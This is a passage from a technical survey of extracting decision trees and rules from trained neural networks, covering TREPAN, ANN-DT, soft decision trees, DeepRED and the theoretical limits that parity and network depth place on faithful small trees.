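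| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 (20.1) | 20.8 (20.1) |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters data. ID2-of-3 also uses m-of-n tests but learns from the original data, and it too was less accurate than TREPAN on all four. The tests alone therefore do not explain TREPAN's advantage, and learning from the network's answers evidently helped.

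TREPAN's protein-coding trees had 10 internal nodes on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. But a TREPAN node can contain many conditions, so comparing the total number of conditions is fairer. By that measure, TREPAN's trees were still much smaller for protein coding, similar in size for heart disease and voting, and twice as large for the promoters.

With two classes, these figures also determine how many of the network's mistakes the trees reproduced. For heart disease, the tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of the patients, and the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate, so only the network was right on 4.3% and only the tree on 1.6%. The network was wrong on 15.5% in total, so the tree made the same mistake on 13.9% of patients, which is about 90% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives 83% for voting, 58% for protein coding and 40% for the promoters. A person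 studying the promoter trees to find out why the network fails would therefore miss most of its errors.

Craven repeated these experiments in his thesis with at least 10,000 examples per split and up to 31 internal nodes. Fidelity rose on all four data sets, to between 89.1% for the promoters and 96.8% for voting. But the promoter trees now had 105.5 conditions on average, compared with 7.0 for C4.5. Craven's explanation is that the promoter networks give significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, so no small tree can describe them well.

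The thesis also prints some of the trees. One for protein coding has just two internal nodes. The first tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do, where each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word. Few people could follow this tree, even though it has so few nodes. A tree for heart disease begins with a test of ten conditions and classifies a patient who meets any four of them as healthy. The ten include being female, having a normal ECG and, surprisingly, having high blood sugar. A physician could notice the last one and question it, which is the purpose of extracting a tree. However, the tree alone does not show whether the network itself associates high blood sugar with health or whether TREPAN added the condition by mistake.

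Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained. One controls the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether a lift should stop or continue. A tree with four internal nodes and 14 conditions made the same decision in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions about equally, but fidelity counts these the same as any other disagreement. The other network predicts the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The extracted tree agreed with it only about 80% of the time on whether the rate would rise or fall, yet trading on the tree's predictions earned nearly as much profit as trading on the network's.

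### Which parts of TREPAN mattered

Craven removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which were responsible for its results. He used six data sets: the original four, one for assigning stress to the letters of English words, and one for diagnosing faults in telephone lines.

On most data sets, trees with single-feature tests were less faithful to the network than trees with m-of-n tests and the same number of nodes. On the promoter data, a tree with a single m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees with single-feature tests. Comparing trees by node count favours m-of-n tests, however, because each test counts as one node regardless of how many conditions it contains.

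TREPAN reached about the same fidelity on all six data sets whether it grew the tree best-first or completed each level before starting the next. The main benefit of growing one node at a time is that the user can stop at any size.

The artificial inputs clearly helped for heart disease, word stress and the promoters. Without them, fidelity on the heart and promoter data often fell as the trees grew. The inputs made little difference for voting or for protein coding, where training cases were already plentiful. They did harm for the telephone faults, which raises the question of how realistic such inputs are.

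### ANN-DT: new inputs between the old ones

TREPAN requires a network that outputs a class. Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws (1999) presented ANN-DT ("artificial neural-network decision tree"), a query-based method that also handles networks with a continuous output, such as a temperature. It produces binary trees.

ANN-DT generates new inputs by interpolating between existing training cases. For example, it could combine a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120 and a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150 to create a patient halfway between them, aged 50 with a blood pressure of 135. If blood pressure tends to rise with age, the new patient fits the pattern. Drawing the two features separately could just as easily produce a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 150.

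For continuous outputs, the standard method is to choose the test that minimises the variance of the outputs in each branch, weighted by the number of cases there. If the network's outputs for four inputs are 10, 12, 30 and 32, their variance is 101. A test that separates the first two from the last two leaves a variance of 1 in each branch. This criterion can overlook an input that matters only in combination with others, as in parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of true inputs is odd. Schmitz and colleagues therefore also examined a criterion that selects an input by how significantly it affects the network's output.

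In three case studies, ANN-DT compared favourably with CART, a standard tree-growing program from 1984 that learns directly from the data. The new criterion had significant benefits in some cases, but three studies are too few to establish when it is worth using.

### Querying deep networks

Query-based methods work on deep networks without modification, although each query takes longer to compute. However, a deep network may compute a function that no small tree can approximate. More queries cannot solve this problem, but they make it possible to find the best tests for a tree of a given size.

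Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a modern method along the lines of TREPAN. It uses ordinary single-feature tests and works on any model, including random forests, which are collections of many decision trees that vote. Its main improvement is the way it generates inputs. It first describes the training data as a mixture of K clusters. Each cluster j has a weight φⱼ and, for each feature i, a normal distribution with mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ. To generate an input for a node where each feature i must lie between sᵢ and tᵢ, the method multiplies each cluster's weight by the probability that the cluster produces such an input:

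φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method picks a cluster with probability proportional to its product, then draws each feature from that cluster's distribution, within the permitted limits.

Suppose there are two equally large clusters of patients, one with an average age of 30 and low blood pressure, the other with an average age of 60 and high blood pressure. The standard deviation of age is 10 in both. At a node for patients over 50, the probability of being over 50 is 0.023 in the younger cluster and 0.841 in the older one. The method therefore draws 97% of its inputs from the older cluster, so they also have high blood pressure. TREPAN uses a separate distribution for each feature and would miss this connection unless it re-estimated those distributions at the node.

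The born-again trees method from 1996 uses rejection sampling, generating inputs for the whole tree and discarding those that do not reach a given node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, obtaining 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues' later method generates only inputs that reach the node.

To decide where to split next, the method uses the Gini impurity, another measure of how mixed the classes are. For a node that an input reaches under the conditions C, this is

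H(C) = (1 − Σ Pr[network answers y | C]²) × Pr[C]

with the sum taken over all classes y. The gain of a test is the node's H minus the H of its two branches. In the earlier example with leaf B, H is 0.063 before the split, and 0.004 and 0.012 in the branches afterwards, so the gain is 0.047. TREPAN selects a leaf by how much disagreement there is to remove. Bastani and colleagues select it by how much the best available test would actually achieve, which avoids choosing a leaf that no single test can improve.

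They also proved that, as the number of generated inputs grows, the extracted tree approaches the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would produce with unlimited data. This guarantees stability but not faithfulness to the network, because a small tree may approximate the network poorly even with unlimited data.

Bastani and colleagues' trees were more faithful than CART trees on every problem they tested, but for neural networks the differences were often small. They measured fidelity with the F₁ score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the tree finds, treating the network's answers as the truth. Their trees scored 0.956 against 0.949 for CART on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin diseases, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. The problems had between 2 and 384 inputs, far fewer than a typical deep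 network for images receives.

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a workshop paper by the same three researchers, describes the CART baseline as a tree grown from the training inputs, with the model's own answers as labels. The comparison therefore measures what the artificial inputs add to a simple query-based method. (The DeepRED study had used C4.5 in the same way as a baseline in 2016.) The workshop paper also shows how a tree can help diagnose a network. Ten networks trained to recognise the origin of wines fell into two groups: five had an F₁ score of at least 0.955, and five scored 0.741 or less. Among the trees extracted from these networks, a test on chlorides near the top was almost perfectly associated with poor performance, and no tree from a good network had one. This does not prove that chlorides caused the errors, but a developer could start by investigating them.

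To test readability, Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students questions about a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes. The students answered more accurately with an extracted tree of 31 nodes than with a shorter list of rules (p = 0.02). When asked which part of the model was relevant for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list. The students all had a background in machine learning, so physicians might find the tree harder to use. The forest was also a poor predictor, with an F₁ score of 0.24 on the true outcomes.

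The same tree showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a lower risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have recommended ways to reduce their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that, within this group, patients with no previous visits had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore withdraw preventive care from people who were healthier only because they had received it.

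### Soft decision trees

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) changed the tree instead of the sampling. Frosst and Hinton said deep networks are hard to explain because they spread information over many units in several layers, and wanted to express the same knowledge as a hierarchy of decisions.

A soft decision tree gives each branch a probability instead of sending each case down a single branch. In the usual design, every internal node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies the sigmoid to it, as a unit in a network does, to get the probability of going right. If a case goes right at the root with probability 0.9 and right again at the next node with probability 0.8, it reaches the leaf below with probability 0.72. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every case. A small change in a weight changes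 the output only slightly, so gradient descent can train all the nodes together, as it does in a network. C4.5 and TREPAN, by contrast, choose their tests one at a time and never revise them.

Frosst and Hinton reported that a soft tree created with the help of a trained network generalised better than one learned directly from the training data. TREPAN's trees had the same advantage over C4.5's, but Frosst and Hinton's setting was closer to modern deep learning.

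Soft trees are harder to read because each node is an oblique split over all the inputs, with a gradual transition instead of a threshold. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each node has 784 weights and a bias, so the 255 such nodes in a soft tree eight levels deep contain about 200,000 numbers. A reader can display a node's weights as an image and follow the most probable path, which involves only eight nodes, but that path does not translate into a short if-then rule.

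### The limits of learning from queries alone

Even when a network behaves like a small tree, finding that tree from queries alone is hard in general. TREPAN and its successors avoid this problem by choosing one test at a time, which is fast but can miss a better tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that converts networks into trees in polynomial time, faster than the best known algorithms for learning trees from data or queries. It is faster because it uses the network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

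The algorithm assumes that, for each path that starts at the root of the tree, a weighted sum of the network's activations shows whether an input satisfies all the tests along that path. It can then look for short paths first and extend only those that the network represents, which avoids searching through all possible trees. The result therefore covers networks that already represent a suitable tree in this way, but it does not guarantee a small tree for an arbitrary deep network.

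### Inputs that could never occur

Both TREPAN's failure on the telephone data and the difficulty with images come from generating related features independently. In the invented data from Lu, Setiono and Liu's example, people with a salary of 75,000 or more had no commission, and everyone else had one. Drawing salary and commission separately would produce many people with both a high salary and a commission. The training data contained no such people, so training did not shape the network's answers for them. TREPAN would still choose tests to reproduce these answers, using up nodes that could have described real people.

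The problem grows with the number of related features. If ten pairs of yes/no features always agree in the real data, and each feature is true half the time, then sampling every feature independently produces agreement in all ten pairs only once in 1,024 samples on average.

The telephone data had 23 features with several known dependencies. Craven's trees had a fidelity of 89.3% when grown with artificial inputs and over 95% when grown from the training cases alone. Drawing the artificial values uniformly, without regard to how common they are, lowered fidelity further. The training cases were enough to describe the model well, even though it was a group of twenty networks with more than 10,000 weights and biases on average.

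Craven points out that uniform sampling, despite producing unrealistic inputs, is reasonable if the tree should be equally faithful to the network everywhere, including far from the training data. Such a tree might show how the network would react to a faulty sensor. For most uses, though, the few nodes in a small tree should cover cases that occur in practice.

As a partial remedy, TREPAN re-estimates the feature distributions at a node when the cases there differ significantly from those higher up. If the tree has separated high salaries from low ones, for example, the new estimates will reflect how common commissions are in each group. In Craven's experiments, however, this made almost no difference to fidelity on any data set. He suggested replacing the separate distributions with a Bayesian network, a model that represents which features depend on which others.

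ANN-DT's interpolation and the clusters of Bastani and colleagues keep more of the relations between features, but neither keeps all of them. Interpolating halfway between two real cases can produce an impossible point if the relation is curved or there is a gap between groups. Bastani and colleagues still draw the features independently within each cluster, and they named more expressive input distributions as an important direction for future work.

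Synthetic queries are least realistic for images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Sampling each pixel independently produces something like television static. Interpolating between a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 produces a faint overlay of both, and sampling around a cluster of images produces their average covered in noise. The network will assign a class to any of these, but a tree that reproduces those answers may reveal little about how the network classifies real digits.

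Craven's other suggestion was to use real, unlabelled inputs and have the network label them. Unlabelled DNA sequences, for example, are plentiful, and a simulator can provide inputs for control problems like the lifts. This is also the most natural solution for images, since there are large collections of unlabelled photographs. It guarantees realistic inputs, but only in their natural proportions. If one photograph in 10,000 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 examples for that node takes ten million photographs, so deeper nodes again run short of data, the problem TREPAN was designed to overcome.

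## Why more hidden layers defeated the early methods

CRED handles only networks with one hidden layer because its procedure has no step for a second. Adding that step is easy, but the longer procedure can produce millions of rules, and the small errors in its trees add up. A different method can avoid these problems, but some functions that a small network computes need an enormous tree, whichever algorithm builds it.

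### The missing step

In a network with two hidden layers, CRED has no trees for the connection between them. Its second set of trees could predict the last hidden layer's terms directly from the inputs, but it would then make no use of what the first hidden layer computes.

Zilke and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to fix this by growing another set of trees for each additional hidden layer. In a network with three hidden layers, the first tree describes the output using conditions on the third layer's activations. Further trees express those conditions in terms of the second layer, then the second-layer conditions in terms of the first, and finally the first-layer conditions in terms of the inputs. The data for all these trees are easy to collect because running the training cases through the network once gives the activations of every layer.

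Some early methods already worked layer by layer. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes Fu's KT as moving backwards this way from the output to the inputs. There was also little demand for extraction from deep networks while they were hard to train. Lal and Mithal cite a 2011 finding that ReLU units make training them easier.

### How substitution multiplies the rules

Suppose a list contains R rules with L terms each, and substitution replaces every term by b rules with t terms each. Each rule then turns into b^L new rules, one for every way of choosing the replacements, with L × t terms each. One round of substitution therefore gives

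R′ = R × b^L
L′ = L × t

Take a list of 3 rules with 2 terms each, and let every term be replaced by 3 rules of 2 terms:

| Hidden layers | Calculation | Rules | Terms per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3² | 27 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 × 3⁴ | 2,187 | 8 |
| 3 | 2,187 × 3⁸ | 14,348,907 | 16 |

A fourth hidden layer would give about 6 × 10¹⁴ rules. The number of terms doubles with each layer and becomes the exponent in the next round. After k hidden layers there are 3^(2^(k+1) − 1) rules, so the exponent itself grows exponentially.

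These figures include every combination, even rules with contradictory terms and duplicate rules. Deleting these can greatly reduce the total when there are few inputs. With eight yes/no inputs, only 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules exist, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. At least 99.95% of the 14,348,907 combinations must then be contradictions or duplicates. If no two rules overlap, at most 256 remain. Numerical inputs allow more distinct rules. For example, ten inputs with ten thresholds each divide the input space into 11¹⁰ boxes, about 26 billion.

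The timing of the deletion also matters. Suppose a hidden layer has five units and the trees use a single threshold for each. If no two rules overlap, at most 32 different rules about this layer can remain after deletion, with at most five terms each, so the next round creates at most 32 × 3⁵ = 7,776 combinations. For a layer of 40 units, the limit is 2⁴⁰ rules, about a trillion, which is too high to help. Zilke and colleagues delete contradictory rules and redundant terms after every layer and report that this cuts time and memory drastically, although many of their runs still exhausted the available memory.

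The number of rules grows because of the substitution, not the trees. Without substitution, the example with three hidden layers needs at most 3 rules for the output, 18 for the third layer, 108 for the second and 648 for the first, or 777 in total. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, to find rules between neighbouring layers and writes them as a logic program. A computer can run this program without substituting one layer's rules into another's. But a physician who wants to know how the network uses a patient's age would have to trace it through several layers of unnamed hidden units.

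*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) traces DeepRED's exponential running time to this term-by-term substitution. The paper's method replaces the whole condition of a rule at once and runs in polynomial time, so the rule explosion is a fault of DeepRED's algorithm.

### Errors from every layer

The errors of CRED's trees can add up even with one hidden layer, and the same reasoning gives a bound for deeper networks. If each of T trees, given the network's true activations from the previous layer, is wrong on at most a fraction e of the same set of cases, the combined rules disagree with the network on at most a fraction T × e of that set, whether or not the errors are independent.

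In the example above, the rules for the output contain at most 6 different terms, the rules for those 6 contain at most 36, and the rules for those 36 contain at most 216. With one tree for the output and one for each term, this makes up to 7 trees for one hidden layer, 43 for two and 259 for three. If each tree is wrong on 1% of the cases, the error bound is 7% for one hidden layer, 43% for two and 259% for three, and a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95% fidelity with three hidden layers, each tree could be wrong on only about one case in 5,200.

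The bound is pessimistic because the answer for a single case does not depend on every tree. Suppose a network has three hidden layers, every path through each tree is two tests long, and the trees are joined into one. A case then depends on 15 trees: the output tree, two for the third layer, four for the second and eight for the first. If each of these is wrong on at most 1% of the cases that reach it, the joined tree disagrees with the network on at most 15%. The limit is 3% with one hidden layer and 7% with two, so the possible error still roughly doubles with each layer.

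Growing each tree until it fits every training case would remove the error on those cases, but larger trees have more and longer rules, and substitution multiplies them. Errors do not add up if the trees happen to be exact, as they were in DeepRED's most successful run on a parity network with five hidden layers. A query-based method avoids the problem because it fits its tree directly to the network's final answers.

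### Hidden units that are not switches

The on/off assumption behind KT and M-of-N is often fair for a sigmoid unit, but a ReLU unit's activation can be any number from zero upwards. Suppose an output unit subtracts h₂'s activation from h₁'s and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. It outputs "yes" when h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, and "no" when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 3. Both hidden units are on each time, so no rule based only on which units are on can distinguish the two cases.

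CRED and DeepRED let C4.5 choose thresholds from the recorded activations, which works for ReLU units too. Lal and Mithal are therefore too strict when they write that all the earlier decompositional methods, including DeepRED, assumed units that are nearly on or off. ReLU units may, however, require many thresholds. To find out whether h₁ exceeds h₂, a tree that tests one unit at a time has to compare each of them with a series of fixed numbers.

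NN2Rules removes the assumption by storing with each rule a linear formula for the unit's activation instead of a fixed level. But its rules can still multiply, because if a unit receives input from p other units with n rules each, there are up to n^p combinations of rules to consider. For ten input units with five rules each, this is 9,765,625 combinations.

Spreading information over many units causes a separate difficulty, even when the units behave like switches. Suppose an output unit is on when at least six of ten hidden units are on. A tree that tests the hidden units one at a time needs at least 210 "on" leaves, one for each way of choosing six units out of ten. Each of these leaves is at least six tests deep. If three rules replace each test, substitution produces at least 210 × 3⁶ = 153,090 combinations for this one output unit. An m-of-n test would describe the output unit in one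 line, but the ten hidden units would still need describing, and they may not mean anything individually.

### Boxes and oblique boundaries

An axis-parallel tree divides the input space into boxes, whereas a network's boundaries are usually oblique. For example, suppose a network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if x₁ is greater than x₂. Its boundary is the diagonal of a square, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase.

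One way to build the staircase is to cut the square into m vertical strips of equal width and give each strip a single threshold for x₂, halfway up its piece of the diagonal. In each strip the tree is wrong on two triangles with a combined area of 1/(4m²), so the total error is 1/(4m). An error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1% takes 250 strips and 500 leaves, whereas a single oblique split gives the exact answer.

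More inputs make this worse. With 25 steps in each of nine directions, a staircase that follows an oblique boundary among ten inputs has 25⁹ columns, or nearly four trillion. A tree can use far fewer if it places its splits more carefully, or only where there are real cases. Still, Zilke and colleagues deliberately included comparisons between numerical inputs in one of their test problems because they considered them hard for trees.

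This obstacle does not depend on the number of hidden layers, because even a network with none can represent the diagonal boundary. It limits every algorithm that produces axis-parallel trees. A method can avoid it only by producing another kind of tree, such as one with oblique conditions like those NeuroLinear used in its rules, but these conditions are harder to read.

### The gap between trees and shallow networks

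*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which a ReLU network with one hidden layer has to imitate an axis-parallel tree. Kumar measures a function's complexity by its Radon total variation, which is roughly the smallest total weight that lets such a network compute the function, with any number of hidden units.

With a single input, the measure is essentially the total amount by which the function's slope changes. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 has a slope of 10. Its slope changes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, for a total of 20. If the ramp rises over a distance of 0.01, the total is 200. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 over no distance, so its total is infinite. Kumar proves that the measure is also infinite with several inputs. Shallow networks whose complexity stays below some fixed limit therefore cannot come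 arbitrarily close to the tree's output.

Smoothing the tree does not always help. Replacing each test with a ramp or a sigmoid generally leaves the complexity infinite once the tree tests two different inputs. Blurring the whole function with a Gaussian makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's upper bound then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The result is quite different if only the class matters. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite complexity that equals 1 inside a box and is lower outside it, so the threshold "at least 1" recovers the box exactly. In Kumar's experiments, networks with 8 to 256 hidden units learned to recognise a box that contained about 60% of the points in a five-dimensional cube. Half the sum of their squared weights, used to estimate complexity, rose from 24.1 for the smallest network to 374.8 for the largest. This is weak evidence for a trade-off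 between fit and complexity, because a network with 32 times as many units also has more weights to sum.

Kumar's theorems concern going from a tree to a network, and only networks with one hidden layer, so they do not show that converting a network into a tree is hard. They also do not limit fidelity, which depends only on the class. They matter to anyone who also wants to use the network's score, for example as a patient's estimated risk. A tree can give the same class as the network for every patient even though its output jumps at boundaries where the network's score changes gradually.

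Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, prove that a network with two hidden layers can reproduce any axis-parallel tree on any finite set of inputs, using a number of units proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. The first hidden layer carries out the tests, the second has a unit for each leaf, and the output adds up the leaves of each class. This agrees with Kumar's result, because the network has a second hidden layer and its ReLU units need very large weights to imitate a jump. A tree that reproduces a network, however, can need exponentially many nodes.

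### Parity needs a tree with 2ⁿ leaves

An axis-parallel tree that computes the parity of n yes/no inputs (1 for an odd number of true inputs, otherwise 0) needs at least 2ⁿ leaves. Suppose that some combination of inputs reaches a leaf whose path does not test the input xᵢ. Changing xᵢ changes the parity but leads to the same leaf, so the tree gives the wrong answer for one of the two combinations. Every path that a combination follows must therefore test all n inputs, which means that at most one of the 2ⁿ combinations can reach each leaf.

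A deep network needs far fewer units. For two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, the parity is

max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

This gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. It takes two ReLU units, and the next layer can do the subtraction as part of its weighted sums. A network can combine eight inputs in four pairs, the four results in two pairs, and the last two results in one. That is seven combinations and 14 hidden units in three layers. In general, the network needs 2(n − 1) units when n is a power of two:

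| Inputs | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 14 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 30 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 5 | 62 | 4,294,967,296 |

Allowing some errors barely shrinks the tree. A leaf that omits even one input is right for exactly half of the combinations that reach it. To agree with the network on 95% of all combinations, a tree for eight inputs still needs at least 231 leaves that test every input.

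Parity is hard for a tree regardless of the network's depth. Kumano and Akutsu describe a network that also computes parity, using a single hidden layer and a number of units proportional to n. Each hidden unit tests whether more than a certain number of inputs are true, and the output unit adds and subtracts the results. CRED would therefore have needed the same 2ⁿ leaves for this network.

The limit comes from the form of the tree, which has to repeat all the remaining tests on every branch. A decision diagram is like a tree except that separate branches can join again. It needs only about 2n nodes for parity, because the only information carried from one input to the next is whether the number of true inputs so far is odd or even. Oblique splits also solve the problem, because a tree that compares the sum of the inputs with different thresholds needs only n + 1 leaves.

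### Networks that defeat oblique trees too

For some deep networks, oblique splits do not help either. Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives a function that rises and falls twice, and each further copy doubles that number. With ten copies, which take 20 hidden units in ten layers, the final output crosses ½ at 1,024 values of x. If the network classifies x as "yes" when this output is above ½, the classification alternates over 1,025 intervals, and a tree that reproduces it needs a leaf for each interval.

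*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses this kind of repeated folding to prove a general limit. Along any straight line through the input space, a tree's answer changes fewer times than the tree has leaves, because each leaf covers at most one interval of the line, even with oblique splits. If the network's answer changes much more often, most of the tree's intervals contain many of the network's, and the tree is wrong on about half of the network's intervals. In the example, a tree with 100 leaves would give the wrong answer throughout at least 40% of the 1,025 intervals.

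Telgarsky proved that for every whole number k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no decision tree with at most 2^(k³) nodes can approximate well. The tree may use oblique splits but must have a constant value at each leaf. Its output differs from the network's by at least 1/64 on average over all inputs between 0 and 1. For k = 3, the network has 62 layers and 93 units, and a tree with 134 million nodes is still too small to approximate it more closely than that.

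The same theorem shows that first compressing a deep network into a shallow one would not always have made the early methods work. A network with at most k layers needs more than 2^k ReLU units to approximate Telgarsky's function any better than the trees do. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related 2016 result by Eldan and Shamir. They found functions that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a moderate number of units, but that a network with one can approximate only if its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

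These are all worst cases, and they rule out only a method that would turn every network into a small, faithful tree. Telgarsky's theorem guarantees only one such network for each k, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on medical records to compute parity or fold its inputs repeatedly. Kumano and Akutsu cite a 2019 result by Hanin and Rolnick that, for piecewise-linear networks with random initial weights, the number of linear pieces along a line through the input space grows on average only in proportion to the network's size. TREPAN's trees for heart disease were both small and faithful, but they came from networks with so few hidden units that they give little indication of how large a tree a deep network would need.

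## DeepRED, which builds trees one layer at a time

DeepRED extends CRED to networks with more than one hidden layer by adding trees for the extra layers. Zilke and colleagues tested it on five small networks, and nearly half of the attempts ran out of memory or time before producing a result. On a parity network, however, DeepRED found a complete set of correct rules, which C4.5 could not learn from the network's outputs alone.

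### The algorithm

The name is short for "Deep neural network Rule Extraction via Decision tree induction". The procedure extracts the rules for one class at a time:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record the activation of every hidden unit.
2. Use C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts, from the last hidden layer's activations, whether the network chooses the class. Read off the rules for the class.
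3. List the distinct terms in these rules. For each term, mark every training case "yes" or "no" according to whether the term is true, and grow a C4.5 tree that predicts this mark from the activations of the layer before.
4. Repeat step 3 for the terms in the new rules, moving back one layer each time, until the trees test only inputs.
5. Return to the rules for the output and replace their terms with the rules about the layer before. Delete rules that contradict themselves, such as "x₁ < 0.1 and x₁ > 0.2", and terms that add nothing, such as "x₁ > 0.4" next to "x₁ > 0.5".
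6. Repeat step 5 until only inputs remain, then start again with the next class.

A term that appears in several rules needs only one tree. Each tree starts with the full set of training cases.

Like CRED, DeepRED never inspects the weights. It automatically drops any hidden unit that no tree tests, as FERNN does. In his master's thesis on the method, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke also tried FERNN's way of removing links with small weights. He left it out because, on sufficiently large data sets, it found no link to remove for most hidden units.

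### A worked example

Take an invented network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two units a₁ and a₂ in the first hidden layer, and two units b₁ and b₂ in the second. Four of its training cases might look like this:

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Class 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Class 1 |
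| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Class 2 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Class 2 |

Suppose that the first tree gives a single rule for class 1: b₁ > 0.5 and b₂ ≤ 0.4. The rule has two terms. For "b₁ > 0.5", DeepRED marks A, B and D "yes" and C "no". For "b₂ ≤ 0.4", it marks A, B and C "yes" and D "no". C4.5 then predicts these marks from a₁ and a₂:

- b₁ > 0.5 if a₁ > 0.6, or if a₁ ≤ 0.6 and a₂ > 0.3
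- b₂ ≤ 0.4 if a₁ ≤ 0.8

These rules contain four distinct terms. Since "a₁ ≤ 0.6" is the opposite of "a₁ > 0.6", the same tree can describe both. Suppose that the trees over the inputs give:

- a₁ > 0.6 if x₁ > 0.5 (and a₁ ≤ 0.6 if x₁ ≤ 0.5)
- a₁ ≤ 0.8 if x₁ ≤ 0.7
- a₂ > 0.3 if x₂ > 0.4, or if x₂ ≤ 0.4 and x₁ > 0.6

Now the merging begins, starting from the output. Replacing the terms about b₁ and b₂ gives two rules for class 1:

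- a₁ > 0.6 and a₁ ≤ 0.8
- a₁ ≤ 0.6 and a₂ > 0.3 and a₁ ≤ 0.8

In the second rule, "a₁ ≤ 0.8" adds nothing to "a₁ ≤ 0.6", so DeepRED deletes it. Replacing the terms about a₁ and a₂ then gives three rules:

- x₁ > 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 0.7
- x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ > 0.4
- x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.4 and x₁ > 0.6

The last one is impossible. Class 1 therefore consists of all cases with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7, and those with x₁ at most 0.5 and x₂ above 0.4. Case A satisfies the first rule and case B the second, while C and D satisfy neither.

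### Removing inputs with RxREN

DeepRED has an optional first step that removes inputs the network barely needs. It comes from RxREN ("rule extraction by reverse engineering the neural network"), a query-based method from 2012. RxREN also produces its own rules, but DeepRED borrows only the pruning:

1. Set one input to zero in every training case and count the cases that the network then gets wrong. Do this for each input in turn.
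2. Remove the input with the lowest count by setting its outgoing weights to zero. If several inputs tie for the lowest count, remove them together.
3. Continue with the next-lowest count for as long as the network's accuracy stays within a limit that the user sets.

Zilke first tried this on a separate network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network had 784 inputs:

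| Inputs left | Error on training cases | Error on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.89% | 4.67% |
| 657 | 0.88% | 4.63% |
| 580 | 1.32% | 4.95% |
| 465 | 4.37% | 6.84% |
| 355 | 11.62% | 12.45% |

The network could do without 127 pixels at no cost, and without 204 at very little, even though Zilke did not retrain it.

Heavier pruning limits how faithful the rules can be to the original network. If pruning lowers the network's accuracy by 10 percentage points, the pruned network must disagree with the original on at least 10% of cases, so even rules that matched the pruned network perfectly would have at most 90% fidelity to the original.

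### Five test networks

Zilke and colleagues had to make their own test networks because researchers rarely published the weights of trained ones. They trained four and built the fifth by hand:

| Problem | Units per layer | Training cases | Test cases | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784-10-5-2 | 12,056 | 2,195 | 98.8% |
| Letter recognition | 16-40-30-26 | 1,239 | 438 | 97.3% |
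| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 99.4% |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 3,348 | 1,652 | 99.0% |
| Parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 150 | 106 | 100% |

The first number in each sequence is the number of inputs, and the last is the number of outputs. The parity network has five hidden layers, and the others each have two.

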